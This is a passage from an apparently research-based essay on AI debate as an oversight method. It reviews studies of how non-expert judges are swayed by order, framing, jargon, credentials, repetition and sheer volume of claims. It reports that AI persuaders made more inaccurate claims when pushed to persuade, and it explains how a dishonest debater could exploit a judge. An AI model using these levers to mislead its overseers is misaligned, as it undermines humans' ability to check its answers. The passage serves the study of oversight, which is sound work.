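Experiments broadly support the prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when pieces of evidence conflicted, and more of it when they differed more in strength. Training participants in the task did not remove the effect. Most experiments with legal evidence have also found recency, though a few found primacy. Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) note in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* that some versions of the theory of coherence-based reasoning predict too much weight on early evidence, while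 others predict too much on late evidence. Debate designers would therefore have to measure the order effect in their own format, as researchers have begun to do with AI debaters.

The story model and the belief-adjustment model may apply under different conditions. Mock jurors whom Pennington and Hastie asked for a single judgment at the end of a case seemed to reason from stories, while those who gave a judgment after each block of evidence seemed to adjust a running total. A debate judge who reports a probability every round may therefore rely less on a good story but be swayed more by the last speech.

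### Competing frames

Each speaker in a debate can describe the dispute in the way that suits him. The garage's speaker might present the repair bill as a matter of road safety, while the customer's speaker might present it as a matter of keeping promises. Political scientists call such a description a frame, and they have tested whether people who hear two opposed frames are harder to manipulate than people who hear one.

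Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, criticised earlier experiments for giving each person only one side. They asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. About 85% were in favour when the question stressed free speech, compared with 45% when it stressed public safety. People who heard both considerations were more likely to take the position that matched their own political principles. This is encouraging for debate, but the experiment tested whether people's answers matched their values. A judge deciding a factual question may hold a mistaken belief just as firmly, and hearing opposing frames could lead her back to it.

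Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, used frames that describe the same facts, which makes the error easier to identify. In a well-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same expected result, but prefer the gamble when they read that the certain programme will let 400 die. Druckman found that these framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had seen it. An opponent is well placed to correct this kind of bias because he only has to point out that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, which the judge can check herself.

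Most rival frames are not equivalent, and one may be much more persuasive than the other. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) ran experiments on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, varying the number and strength of the frames participants received. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving opinion close to that of people who had seen neither. But a strong frame generally prevailed over a weak one, even when people encountered the weak one more often. Sometimes the weak frame backfired and pushed opinion further towards the other side.

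In these experiments, Chong and Druckman counted a frame as strong if other people, asked beforehand, found it effective. They did not test whether the arguments were sound, and they warned in *Framing Theory* (2007) that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration, lies or prejudice. Their results show that competition favours the side with the more effective frame, so debate's supporters need a separate reason to think that this will usually be the honest side.

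Even when opposing frames cancel out, the result may be no better than having no debate. If safety and promise-keeping sway the neighbour equally in opposite directions, she reaches the same view she would have reached from the bill and the quote alone.

### What a rival story can and cannot undo

An opponent is most useful when one side's advantage comes from having the only well-told story, as in Pennington and Hastie's experiment. The customer's speaker can also correct a story that the neighbour has partly invented. If she assumes that the mechanic was about to close, he can show that the repair took place at ten in the morning, but only if she mentions the assumption or he guesses it.

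A speaker can do less when the true account is the less convincing story. Suppose the garage really rang for permission, but an unrelated fault wiped out its telephone records for that week. The customer's speaker can describe a greedy garage that never rang and has now invented an excuse. The garage's speaker has equal time but must ask the neighbour to believe in a coincidence. Even if both speakers were more skilled, the garage's speaker might still be at a disadvantage.

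The order of the speeches creates a different kind of error, because the judge has to take in one before the other, even if the debaters write them at the same time. If she begins to lean towards the first speaker, she may discount the reply meant to correct her. If she gives too much weight to the latest speech, adding another reply only shifts the advantage to the other side.

Experimenters can partly correct this problem by showing the speeches in the opposite order to a second judge. In the numerical example, the two judges would finish at 0.32 and 0.68, which average to 0.5. Randomising the order across many debates also stops it from consistently favouring the true or the false answer, though it can still bias any single verdict.

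A debater could instead warn the judge about the bias. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a study in which warning people about the power of first impressions somewhat reduced primacy. Carlson and Russo cited unpublished evidence that people can reduce predecisional distortion once they know about it, though their own participants distorted the evidence despite the video about hasty opinions. If the debater doesn't know whether the judge gives too much weight to the first speech or the last, his warning might make her error worse.

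## How judges without expertise weigh arguments

In the dispute over the repair bill, the neighbour could read the quote herself, but she could not follow the lecture on caliper tolerances. She still had to decide how much weight to give the lecture. Two theories of persuasion from around 1980 predict that someone in her position will judge it largely by something other than its content.

### Two routes to persuasion

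In the elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments themselves. A listener who does a lot of it takes the central route and changes her mind if the arguments seem good, while one who does little takes the peripheral route and relies on a cue, such as the speaker's credentials. To take the central route, she needs the motivation to think the arguments through, which comes from caring about the question, and the ability to do so, which requires enough knowledge, time and concentration. If she lacks either, she relies more on peripheral cues.

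Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people examine the content of a message, and in heuristic processing they apply a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right. People can do both at once. In an experiment that Chaiken and Maheswaran published in 1994, people with good reason to concentrate read an ambiguous description of a telephone answering machine. Although they read it carefully, they interpreted it more favourably when it came from a credible source.

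Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the effect of motivation. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students believed the exam might begin the following year, when it would affect them, and half believed it might begin in ten years. Half believed the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half believed it came from a class at a local high school. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, and one weak argument was that a friend of the proposal's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

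The table shows average support for the exam on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more support. A separate group of students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would begin, and who proposed it | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
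| In ten years, high-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who thought the exam might affect them, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points compared with weak ones, while the commission's name raised it by only 0.1. Among the other students, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 points and the name 0.7. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of debate, since a judge who cares about her verdict should pay more attention to arguments than to credentials.

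However, Petty and colleagues classed arguments as "strong" because students in an earlier test had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts, not because the arguments were sound. The students in the experiment itself also could not check whether exams had really reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. Motivation made them respond to how good an argument seemed, and a debater with the wrong answer can also produce arguments that seem good.

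Some techniques may work better on attentive listeners. In another experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, rhetorical questions made people think harder about a message that did not affect them, but disrupted the thinking of people who already had a reason to concentrate.

### When quantity stands in for quality

Petty and colleagues used eight arguments in every recording because, as they pointed out, a listener can notice that one side has many arguments without thinking about any of them. This made an earlier experiment hard to interpret. Chaiken (1980) had found that students with a personal stake in an issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Students without a stake responded to the speaker's likeability and not to the number of arguments. The students with a stake may have thought about the content, or they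 may only have noticed how many arguments there were.

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave people either three or nine arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) summarise the result in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. People who seemed to be following rules of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument message, even when all six additional arguments were weak. Additional strong arguments also further persuaded people with a personal stake, but additional weak ones put them off.

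Adding weak points therefore helps a debater when the judge is inattentive, but hurts when the judge is attentive and can recognise them. The experiments do not show what happens when the judge is attentive but cannot recognise weak points, which is the usual position of a debate judge.

Researchers have also disputed how large these effects are. The dispute began with a related 1983 experiment, which found that the quality of arguments mattered more to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities, repeated this one with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, people found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but need for cognition did not reliably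 change the size of the difference.

Petty and Cacioppo criticised the Many Labs procedure. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu reported that a revised procedure produced the original pattern while the Many Labs version did not. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* describes a further test with 1,219 people in nine places. The revised procedure produced the pattern again, but the effect was much smaller, accounting for roughly 2% of the differences in people's attitudes. The test did not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs version.

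That dispute is about a personality trait, so it doesn't affect the 1981 result on personal relevance. It does matter for choosing judges, because recruiting people who enjoy thinking would probably make debates only slightly less vulnerable to weak arguments.

### Motivated but unable

A debate judge usually has the motivation that the students with no personal stake lacked. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on accuracy, and a juror or a paid evaluator generally wants to get the answer right. But the judge lacks ability, because developers need debate for questions that exceed her knowledge. Paying her more, or reminding her how much depends on the verdict, would not give her that knowledge.

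Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a civil trial and asked each for a verdict. The plaintiff said that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer at work. The defence accepted that he had been exposed to PCBs, so the only question was whether they had caused his cancer. One scientist testified for each side.

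Cooper and colleagues varied the language and credentials of the plaintiff's scientist. In the plain version he said PCBs caused liver disease and damaged the immune system, while in the technical version he spoke of "hepatomegalocytosis" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The plaintiff's scientist had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. The defence's scientist always used technical language and had excellent credentials.

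| Plaintiff's scientist | Jurors | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials raised the estimated chance that PCBs were responsible by 47 percentage points when the testimony was technical, but did not help when it was plain. With plain testimony, the scientist with modest credentials did slightly better, though this could have been chance. Both theories predict this pattern if technical language prevents people from assessing the evidence, so that they rely on credentials instead.

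The verdicts are weaker evidence than the article implies. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but an exact test on groups of 12 and 16 people gives about 0.18. The jurors' probability estimates are stronger evidence. The jurors also did well on a short factual quiz about the testimony, averaging about seven out of ten with no clear difference between the versions, so they could apparently remember what a scientist had claimed but not tell whether he was right.

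Someone who cannot assess an argument can reasonably assume that a leading cancer researcher is more likely to be right about cancer than an obscure one. But in this trial, strong credentials only made the plaintiff's scientist the equal of his opponent, so they gave jurors little reason to be 96% sure of his side. Credentials also cannot explain why jurors were 96% sure when this distinguished scientist used technical language but only 53% sure when he did not. That difference fits the definition of exploitation, because his vocabulary had no bearing on what had caused the cancer.

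The effect occurred even though the jurors heard an opposing expert. But neither scientist faced cross-examination, and the jurors did not discuss the case. Research on real and simulated trials has examined such safeguards more fully, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that they only sometimes help jurors notice flaws in scientific evidence.

A judge cannot use personal credentials to choose between two copies of the same AI model, but the copies can still cite impressive institutions or write like specialists.

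A judge can also assess some parts of a question better than others in the same debate. According to the theories, an honest debater therefore has a reason to direct her to the part she can assess, such as the wording of the garage's quote, and a dishonest debater has a reason to keep her away from it.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

Some cues affect a listener without her consciously applying a rule. One is processing fluency, or how easily someone takes in information. People tend to mistake this ease for a sign that the information is true. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999), people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read.

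Repetition has a similar effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false, but ratings of new statements did not rise in the same way. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found it even for statements that contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari.

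Both sides in a debate can repeat themselves many times, and an opponent who quotes a false claim to rebut it also repeats it. This probably does less harm than leaving the claim unanswered, since Wood and Porter found that corrections usually move people towards the facts. But a debater who restates the same point in every round may make it somewhat more persuasive to the judge through repetition alone.

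Technical language is hard to read, so the finding that it can make a witness more convincing seems to conflict with the effect of fluency. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Daniel Oppenheimer, 2006) tested the effects of needless complexity. In one experiment, replacing words in applications to a graduate programme with longer synonyms made readers less willing to admit the applicants. In another, people who read the more complicated of two translations of Descartes thought the author less intelligent, even when they knew who he was.

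When the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously short of toner, the readers did not hold the difficulty against the author, and even overcorrected for it. An opponent might prompt a similar correction by pointing out that a speech is hard to follow because of its vocabulary, not its subject. But if judges overcorrect in the same way, they could treat a necessary technical term as a trick.

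The two sets of results may differ because readers ask why a text is difficult. They may blame the subject when a distinguished scientist is hard to follow, but blame the writer when it is an applicant to a literature course. Consistent with this, technical language in Cooper and colleagues' trial helped only the scientist with strong credentials, and the one with modest credentials seemed if anything less convincing when he used it. The explanation is speculative, and the Descartes result doesn't fit it easily, since he had excellent credentials. Because jargon and length can help or hurt a debater, experimenters have had to test their effects inside debates.

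### How AI systems persuade people

Research on AI persuasion points to the quantity of information as a cue, one that earlier psychologists could vary only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025; also published in *Science*), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade its partner of an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

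The researchers gave the models eight different strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving models information about the listener added only about 0.4 points in total, which makes tailoring look less powerful than it did in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.

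When the models gave more information, it was often less accurate, although they had been rewarded only for changing minds, not for saying false things. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In another test, a second model chose from at least a dozen possible replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models tested, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

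False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use invented information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference. Inaccuracy was probably a by-product, perhaps because a model that produces as many factual claims as it can runs out of accurate ones. This is mildly reassuring because it gives a debater little reason to prefer a false claim to a true one, but listeners are still exposed to the false claims that come with the rest.

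*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people over 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The text conversations about British policy typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

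The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see its instructions and read what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Coached debaters made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

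### Argument or cue?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why a list of thirty-seven claims might persuade someone. She might have considered the claims and found many of them convincing, she might be swayed by the sheer number of claims, or she might have found the one argument that appeals to her, which a longer list is more likely to include. The researchers conclude that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

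Some evidence suggests that judges without expertise use the number of claims as a cue to an argument's strength. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The AI's advantage over people was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4), although those listeners also had more to learn.

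Other findings suggest that people were thinking about what they read. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. When the researchers slowed the AI down, its ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much listeners felt they had learned. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed through peripheral cues fade faster, but the AI's effect faded proportionally no faster than that of the human persuaders. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

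Which account is right may not matter much for debate, because the accounts concern whether a judge thought about the claims, while debate depends on whether her verdict is correct. If she considers thirty-seven claims as carefully as she can but cannot check any of them, she has taken the central route and may still be wrong.

A claim that a judge cannot check can still be evidence, depending on how easily the debater could have made it if his answer were false. Thirty-seven plausible claims would be informative if only the correct side could find that many, but not if a capable model can find as many for either answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge begins undecided and lets each claim multiply the odds on the debater's answer by 1.1. Twelve claims would raise her confidence in that answer to 76%, and thirty-seven would raise it to 97%, even if the debater could have argued just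 as fluently for the other side.

An honest opponent could help the judge by identifying false claims, the task at which the persuasion experiments show listeners are weakest. In the 2025 study's most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and roughly 30% were inaccurate. An opponent would therefore have six or seven errors to point out. But without a quotation or other evidence she can verify, the judge only hears one debater assert a fact and the other deny it.

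### Persuasion without an opponent

The persuaders in these experiments had no opponents, and the listeners were not neutral judges. Each listener gave her own opinion on a policy question at the start and again at the end. The questions had no agreed answer, so the experiments could not measure a truth advantage. They resemble consultancy more than debate, and they roughly indicate how much a current model might gain from volume when no opponent answers it.

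Opposition should reduce the advantage of making many claims. If both debaters are copies of one model, each can make as many claims as the other, so a judge who counts claims will have no reason to change her mind. Researchers also limit the length of each turn. Carro and colleagues and Michael and colleagues set limits of roughly 100 to 125 words, well below the AI's usual 294. The persuasion results suggest that such limits save the judge time and also make it harder to sway her with the number of claims.

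Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI has had little visible effect on elections because people outside experiments rarely pay attention to it. When one American campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those it contacted replied. A debate judge lacks the protection of inattention because, like the participants in the experiments, she has agreed to read every word.

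Even with equal word limits, one speaker can have an advantage. The customer's speaker can say in one sentence that worn calipers always overheat within a month. If that is false, the garage's speaker may need several sentences to explain why, and the neighbour must understand them. He then has room to answer only some of the other speaker's claims, and the neighbour may count the rest as conceded.

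## What adversarial trials show

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States have long used a procedure much like debate. Two lawyers argue opposite sides of a case, and a judge or jury who did not investigate it decides between them. In much of continental Europe, the judge questions the witnesses herself. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about which system is better at finding the truth, and since the 1970s researchers have tested parts of the argument in experiments.

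### Keeping the case open

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended partisan lawyers as a remedy for bias. He thought that someone hearing a dispute soon recognises a familiar pattern in it and settles on an explanation, then welcomes whatever confirms that explanation and pays less attention to everything else. He called this a tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Two committed advocates counter it, in his view, because each insists on a different reading of the case until the judge has heard both in full.

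The danger of bias may be greatest when the judge is also the investigator. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaška, 1975) explains that a continental judge needs to know something about the case to question witnesses usefully, so she first reads a file summarising what they are likely to say. The file gives her a tentative theory, which influences what she asks and which answers she finds believable. *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, by the American appeals judge Richard Markus, adds that a court with a preferred conclusion will select and interpret evidence much as an advocate would.

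A judge who only listens has less need to form an early theory of the case, but she may form one anyway. Carlson and Russo's mock jurors had nothing to investigate, yet most of them read new evidence as favouring whichever side they thought was ahead. If Fuller is right that adversarial trials guard against this bias, the protection must come from the second advocate as well as the judge's passive role.

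### The same facts from one speaker or two

Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested Fuller's claim in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*. College students judged whether a man attacked in a tavern brawl had used more force than the law of self-defence allowed. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting the force was lawful and 25 suggesting it was not. The researchers had led half the students to expect the defendant was guilty. In the adversary version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements that helped their side. In the other version, one person read out all 50 statements, still grouped by the side they helped.

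Among students who had not been led to expect a particular verdict, verdicts did not differ significantly between the one-speaker and two-speaker versions. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more gave a guilty verdict after hearing one speaker than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when the students had heard only the incriminating facts.

Both groups heard the same facts, so the defence speaker added no information. Students who heard a speaker labelled "prosecution" may have realised that they were hearing only one side, while those who heard a single speaker list incriminating facts may have taken the list for a neutral report. This would be a benefit of having an opponent, but it is not exposure in the sense used for debate, because no speaker identified or answered the students' bias.

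Damaška accepted the results but disputed that the experiment compared two legal systems. The students applied a legal standard to facts that had apparently already been established, as a judge does when listening to closing arguments, and did not have to weigh witnesses' testimony. Neither version included the active, questioning judge who defines the continental system, and continental lawyers also make opposing closing arguments. Damaška concluded that the experiment supported a narrower claim, that in close cases two one-sided summaries counteract an expectation of guilt better than one speaker's summary of both sides.

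That narrower claim is still relevant to debate because a debate judge usually hears arguments about evidence instead of gathering it. But the single speaker in the experiment presented both sides, unlike the adviser in consultancy. The experiment therefore suggests that debate might have some advantage even over a balanced report, at least when the judge already leans toward one side.

The experiment does not show that the induced expectation was wrong. Nobody had established whether the defendant's force was lawful, so the students who resisted the expectation may have been the ones who were mistaken. Damaška also distinguishes reducing wrongful convictions from reducing errors overall. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty and a biased judge convicts them all, making 20 mistakes. If hearing two advocates leads her to acquit 12 of the innocent defendants and 18 of the guilty ones,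 she wrongly convicts only 8 people, but her mistakes rise to 26. A court may reasonably prefer the second result because it regards convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty. The same change would make a debate judge less accurate if her only task is to pick the true answer.

The case was also unusually sensitive to bias because the facts were split evenly, 25 to 25, and favored neither side.

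Damaška proposed an experiment that would have measured accuracy. Researchers would film a staged crime, list everything a viewer could observe in it, and show the film to people who would then serve as witnesses. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, while others would listen to lawyers examine and cross-examine them. Half the judges in each group would start with a false impression of what usually happens in such cases. The researchers would then check the judges' findings against the film. Debate experiments that use stories with known answers measure accuracy in the same way.

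### How hard advocates search

In the 1972 experiment, the researchers chose which facts the judges heard, whereas in a real trial the lawyers have to find the facts themselves. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in another self-defence case. A man called Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down. The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which to pass on to a judge.

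Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled the facts each student found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of them favoured that student's side.

Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. With 50% or 75% in their favour, the difference was not significant. Partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while neutral students passed on roughly the mixture they had found.

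Lind and colleagues then paired the students' selections to work out what a judge would have received. The table shows the approximate percentage of facts that favoured one side. Where only one lawyer was a partisan, the percentage is for that lawyer's side.

| Share of discovered facts favouring the side | Two neutral lawyers | One partisan, one neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
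| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

When both lawyers were partisans, they made an uneven case look more even, mostly because the one with the weaker case bought more facts. That lawyer bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful to their side, while the lawyer with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. If each passed on only the helpful facts, about 35% of the facts the judge received would favour the weaker side, close to the 36% that Lind and colleagues observed.

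Competition did not give the judge more information overall. Pairs of partisans presented between 18 and 19 different facts on average, and the other pairs between 19 and 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This contradicts the usual argument that rival lawyers together uncover everything relevant. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates keep searching because each is paid for winning, but the law students searched less when they already seemed to be ahead.

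### False balance

Whether the more even picture misleads a judge depends on why the evidence first looked uneven. If the early facts favoured one side only by chance, the weaker side's extra searching corrects the error, which Lind and colleagues regard as a possible strength of adversary procedure. But the extra searching makes the stronger case look weaker than it is if the early facts were representative.

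A judge who sided with whichever party had more of the facts would still decide correctly at 36% to 64%, but she would have less protection against her other errors. For example, a bias that added 20 percentage points to the weaker side's share would not change her verdict if it raised that share from 25% to 45%, but it would if it raised the share from 36% to 56%.

Equal word limits can worsen false balance in a debate. Suppose the garage has 15 records suggesting that it telephoned the customer and five suggesting that it did not, and each speaker has time to discuss four. The opponent's four records keep the neighbour from hearing only the garage's selection, but she may now think the evidence is evenly divided. The garage's speaker can correct this by using some of his time to tell her how many records support each side, provided that she can verify the count.

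Partisan lawyers can also change the evidence. Damaška warns that a witness who prepares with a lawyer may fill gaps in her memory with whatever suits the lawyer's case, and later mistake these additions for things she saw. In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980), witnesses to an incident spoke to an interviewer playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer before they testified. After a partisan interview, their testimony leaned towards the interviewer's client. Cross-examination may not repair such testimony, because the witness sincerely believes it. Short-story debates avoid this problem because a debater cannot alter the text, but it could return if debaters were allowed to question people or other AI systems and report the answers.

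Advocates may mislead themselves as well. In the 1973 experiment, partisans facing another partisan passed on slightly more unfavourable facts than those facing a neutral lawyer. Lind and colleagues suggest that these partisans were so eager to win that they mistook the facts for helpful ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues more generally that playing an adversarial role shifts people's beliefs and their reading of the evidence towards the side they represent. An honest debater could therefore overstate a correct case without realising it, and give the opponent an error to attack.

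### Opposing experts and cross-examination

The expert witnesses in Cooper and colleagues' mock trial contradicted each other, but neither directly addressed the other's methods. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) included an expert who did. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either higher-quality or lower-quality research. Some jurors read only this expert's evidence, while others also read evidence from a prosecution expert, who in one version addressed the defence expert's methods.

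An effective rebuttal should have lowered jurors' trust in the poor research but not in the good research. Instead, jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general. They convicted more often when a prosecution expert appeared, whether or not that expert discussed the research methods. The opponent had identified the flaw, as the argument for debate requires, but the jurors did not use this information to tell good research from bad.

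General scepticism can still improve verdicts if the evidence jurors discount is usually poor. But it also lets a debater with the wrong answer benefit from contradicting sound evidence, because a judge who distrusts both experts falls back on what she already believed.

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Damaška doubted that anyone had shown this, and quoted Judge Marvin Frankel, who called it a weapon "equally lethal for heroes and villains". A hostile lawyer may uncover a witness's mistake or make a reliable witness seem confused.

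In *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence*, Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination helped jurors. Their result may differ from Levett and Kovera's because a cross-examiner can ask an expert to admit a specific omission. A juror can understand that a study had no comparison group once its author concedes it, but when two experts disagree, she has to decide which to believe. If this explanation is right, debates should work better when debaters have to answer each other's direct questions. But the two experiments used different materials, which could also explain the difference.

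### The effect of a better lawyer

If trials depended only on the facts and the law, it would matter little which competent lawyer a defendant had. This is hard to test by comparing lawyers' records, because strong lawyers may attract different cases. Some courts assign lawyers almost at random, which allows a fairer comparison.

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where about one defendant in five was assigned to the public defender's office and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. Compared with the private lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compared public defenders in the Las Vegas area, whose office assigned cases at random. On average,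 clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience received prison terms 17% shorter than clients of a lawyer in their first year.

These are large differences between people doing the same job in the same courts, but they do not measure how far a better speech can sway a jury, because a lawyer's work begins long before the trial. A good defender may find a new witness, negotiate a better plea or advise a client against going to trial. Philadelphia's public defenders worked in teams with investigators, while many appointed lawyers worked alone for low fees. Some of the advantage that looks like technique may therefore have come from finding evidence the judge needed.

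The studies also cannot show whether the better lawyers made outcomes more accurate. Fewer convictions could mean that more innocent people went free, more guilty people did, or both. The researchers compared only defence lawyers, whereas two copies of one AI model debating each other should be equally skilled.

### Model judges and model advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) isolated the effect of written argument by using language models as both lawyers and judges. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument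 from each side and chose a winner.

Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments should have chosen each advocate about half the time. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, persuadability is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

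Judges' average persuadability across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairing for each judge, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of cases. The averages slightly overstate the effect because the formula uses only the size of the gap between advocates, not which one is ahead, so chance differences count as persuasion. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge who decided by coin toss would score around 0.04. Still, Suttle and Lillis found that every judge favoured some advocates by more than chance could easily explain.

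A judge can score low because it holds to its own view of the law or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments and counted how many verdicts changed. They also asked each judge to decide the cases without arguments, then showed it one argument for the opposite conclusion. The table gives results for six of the judges.

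| Judge | Average persuadability | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.12 | 14% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.20 | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

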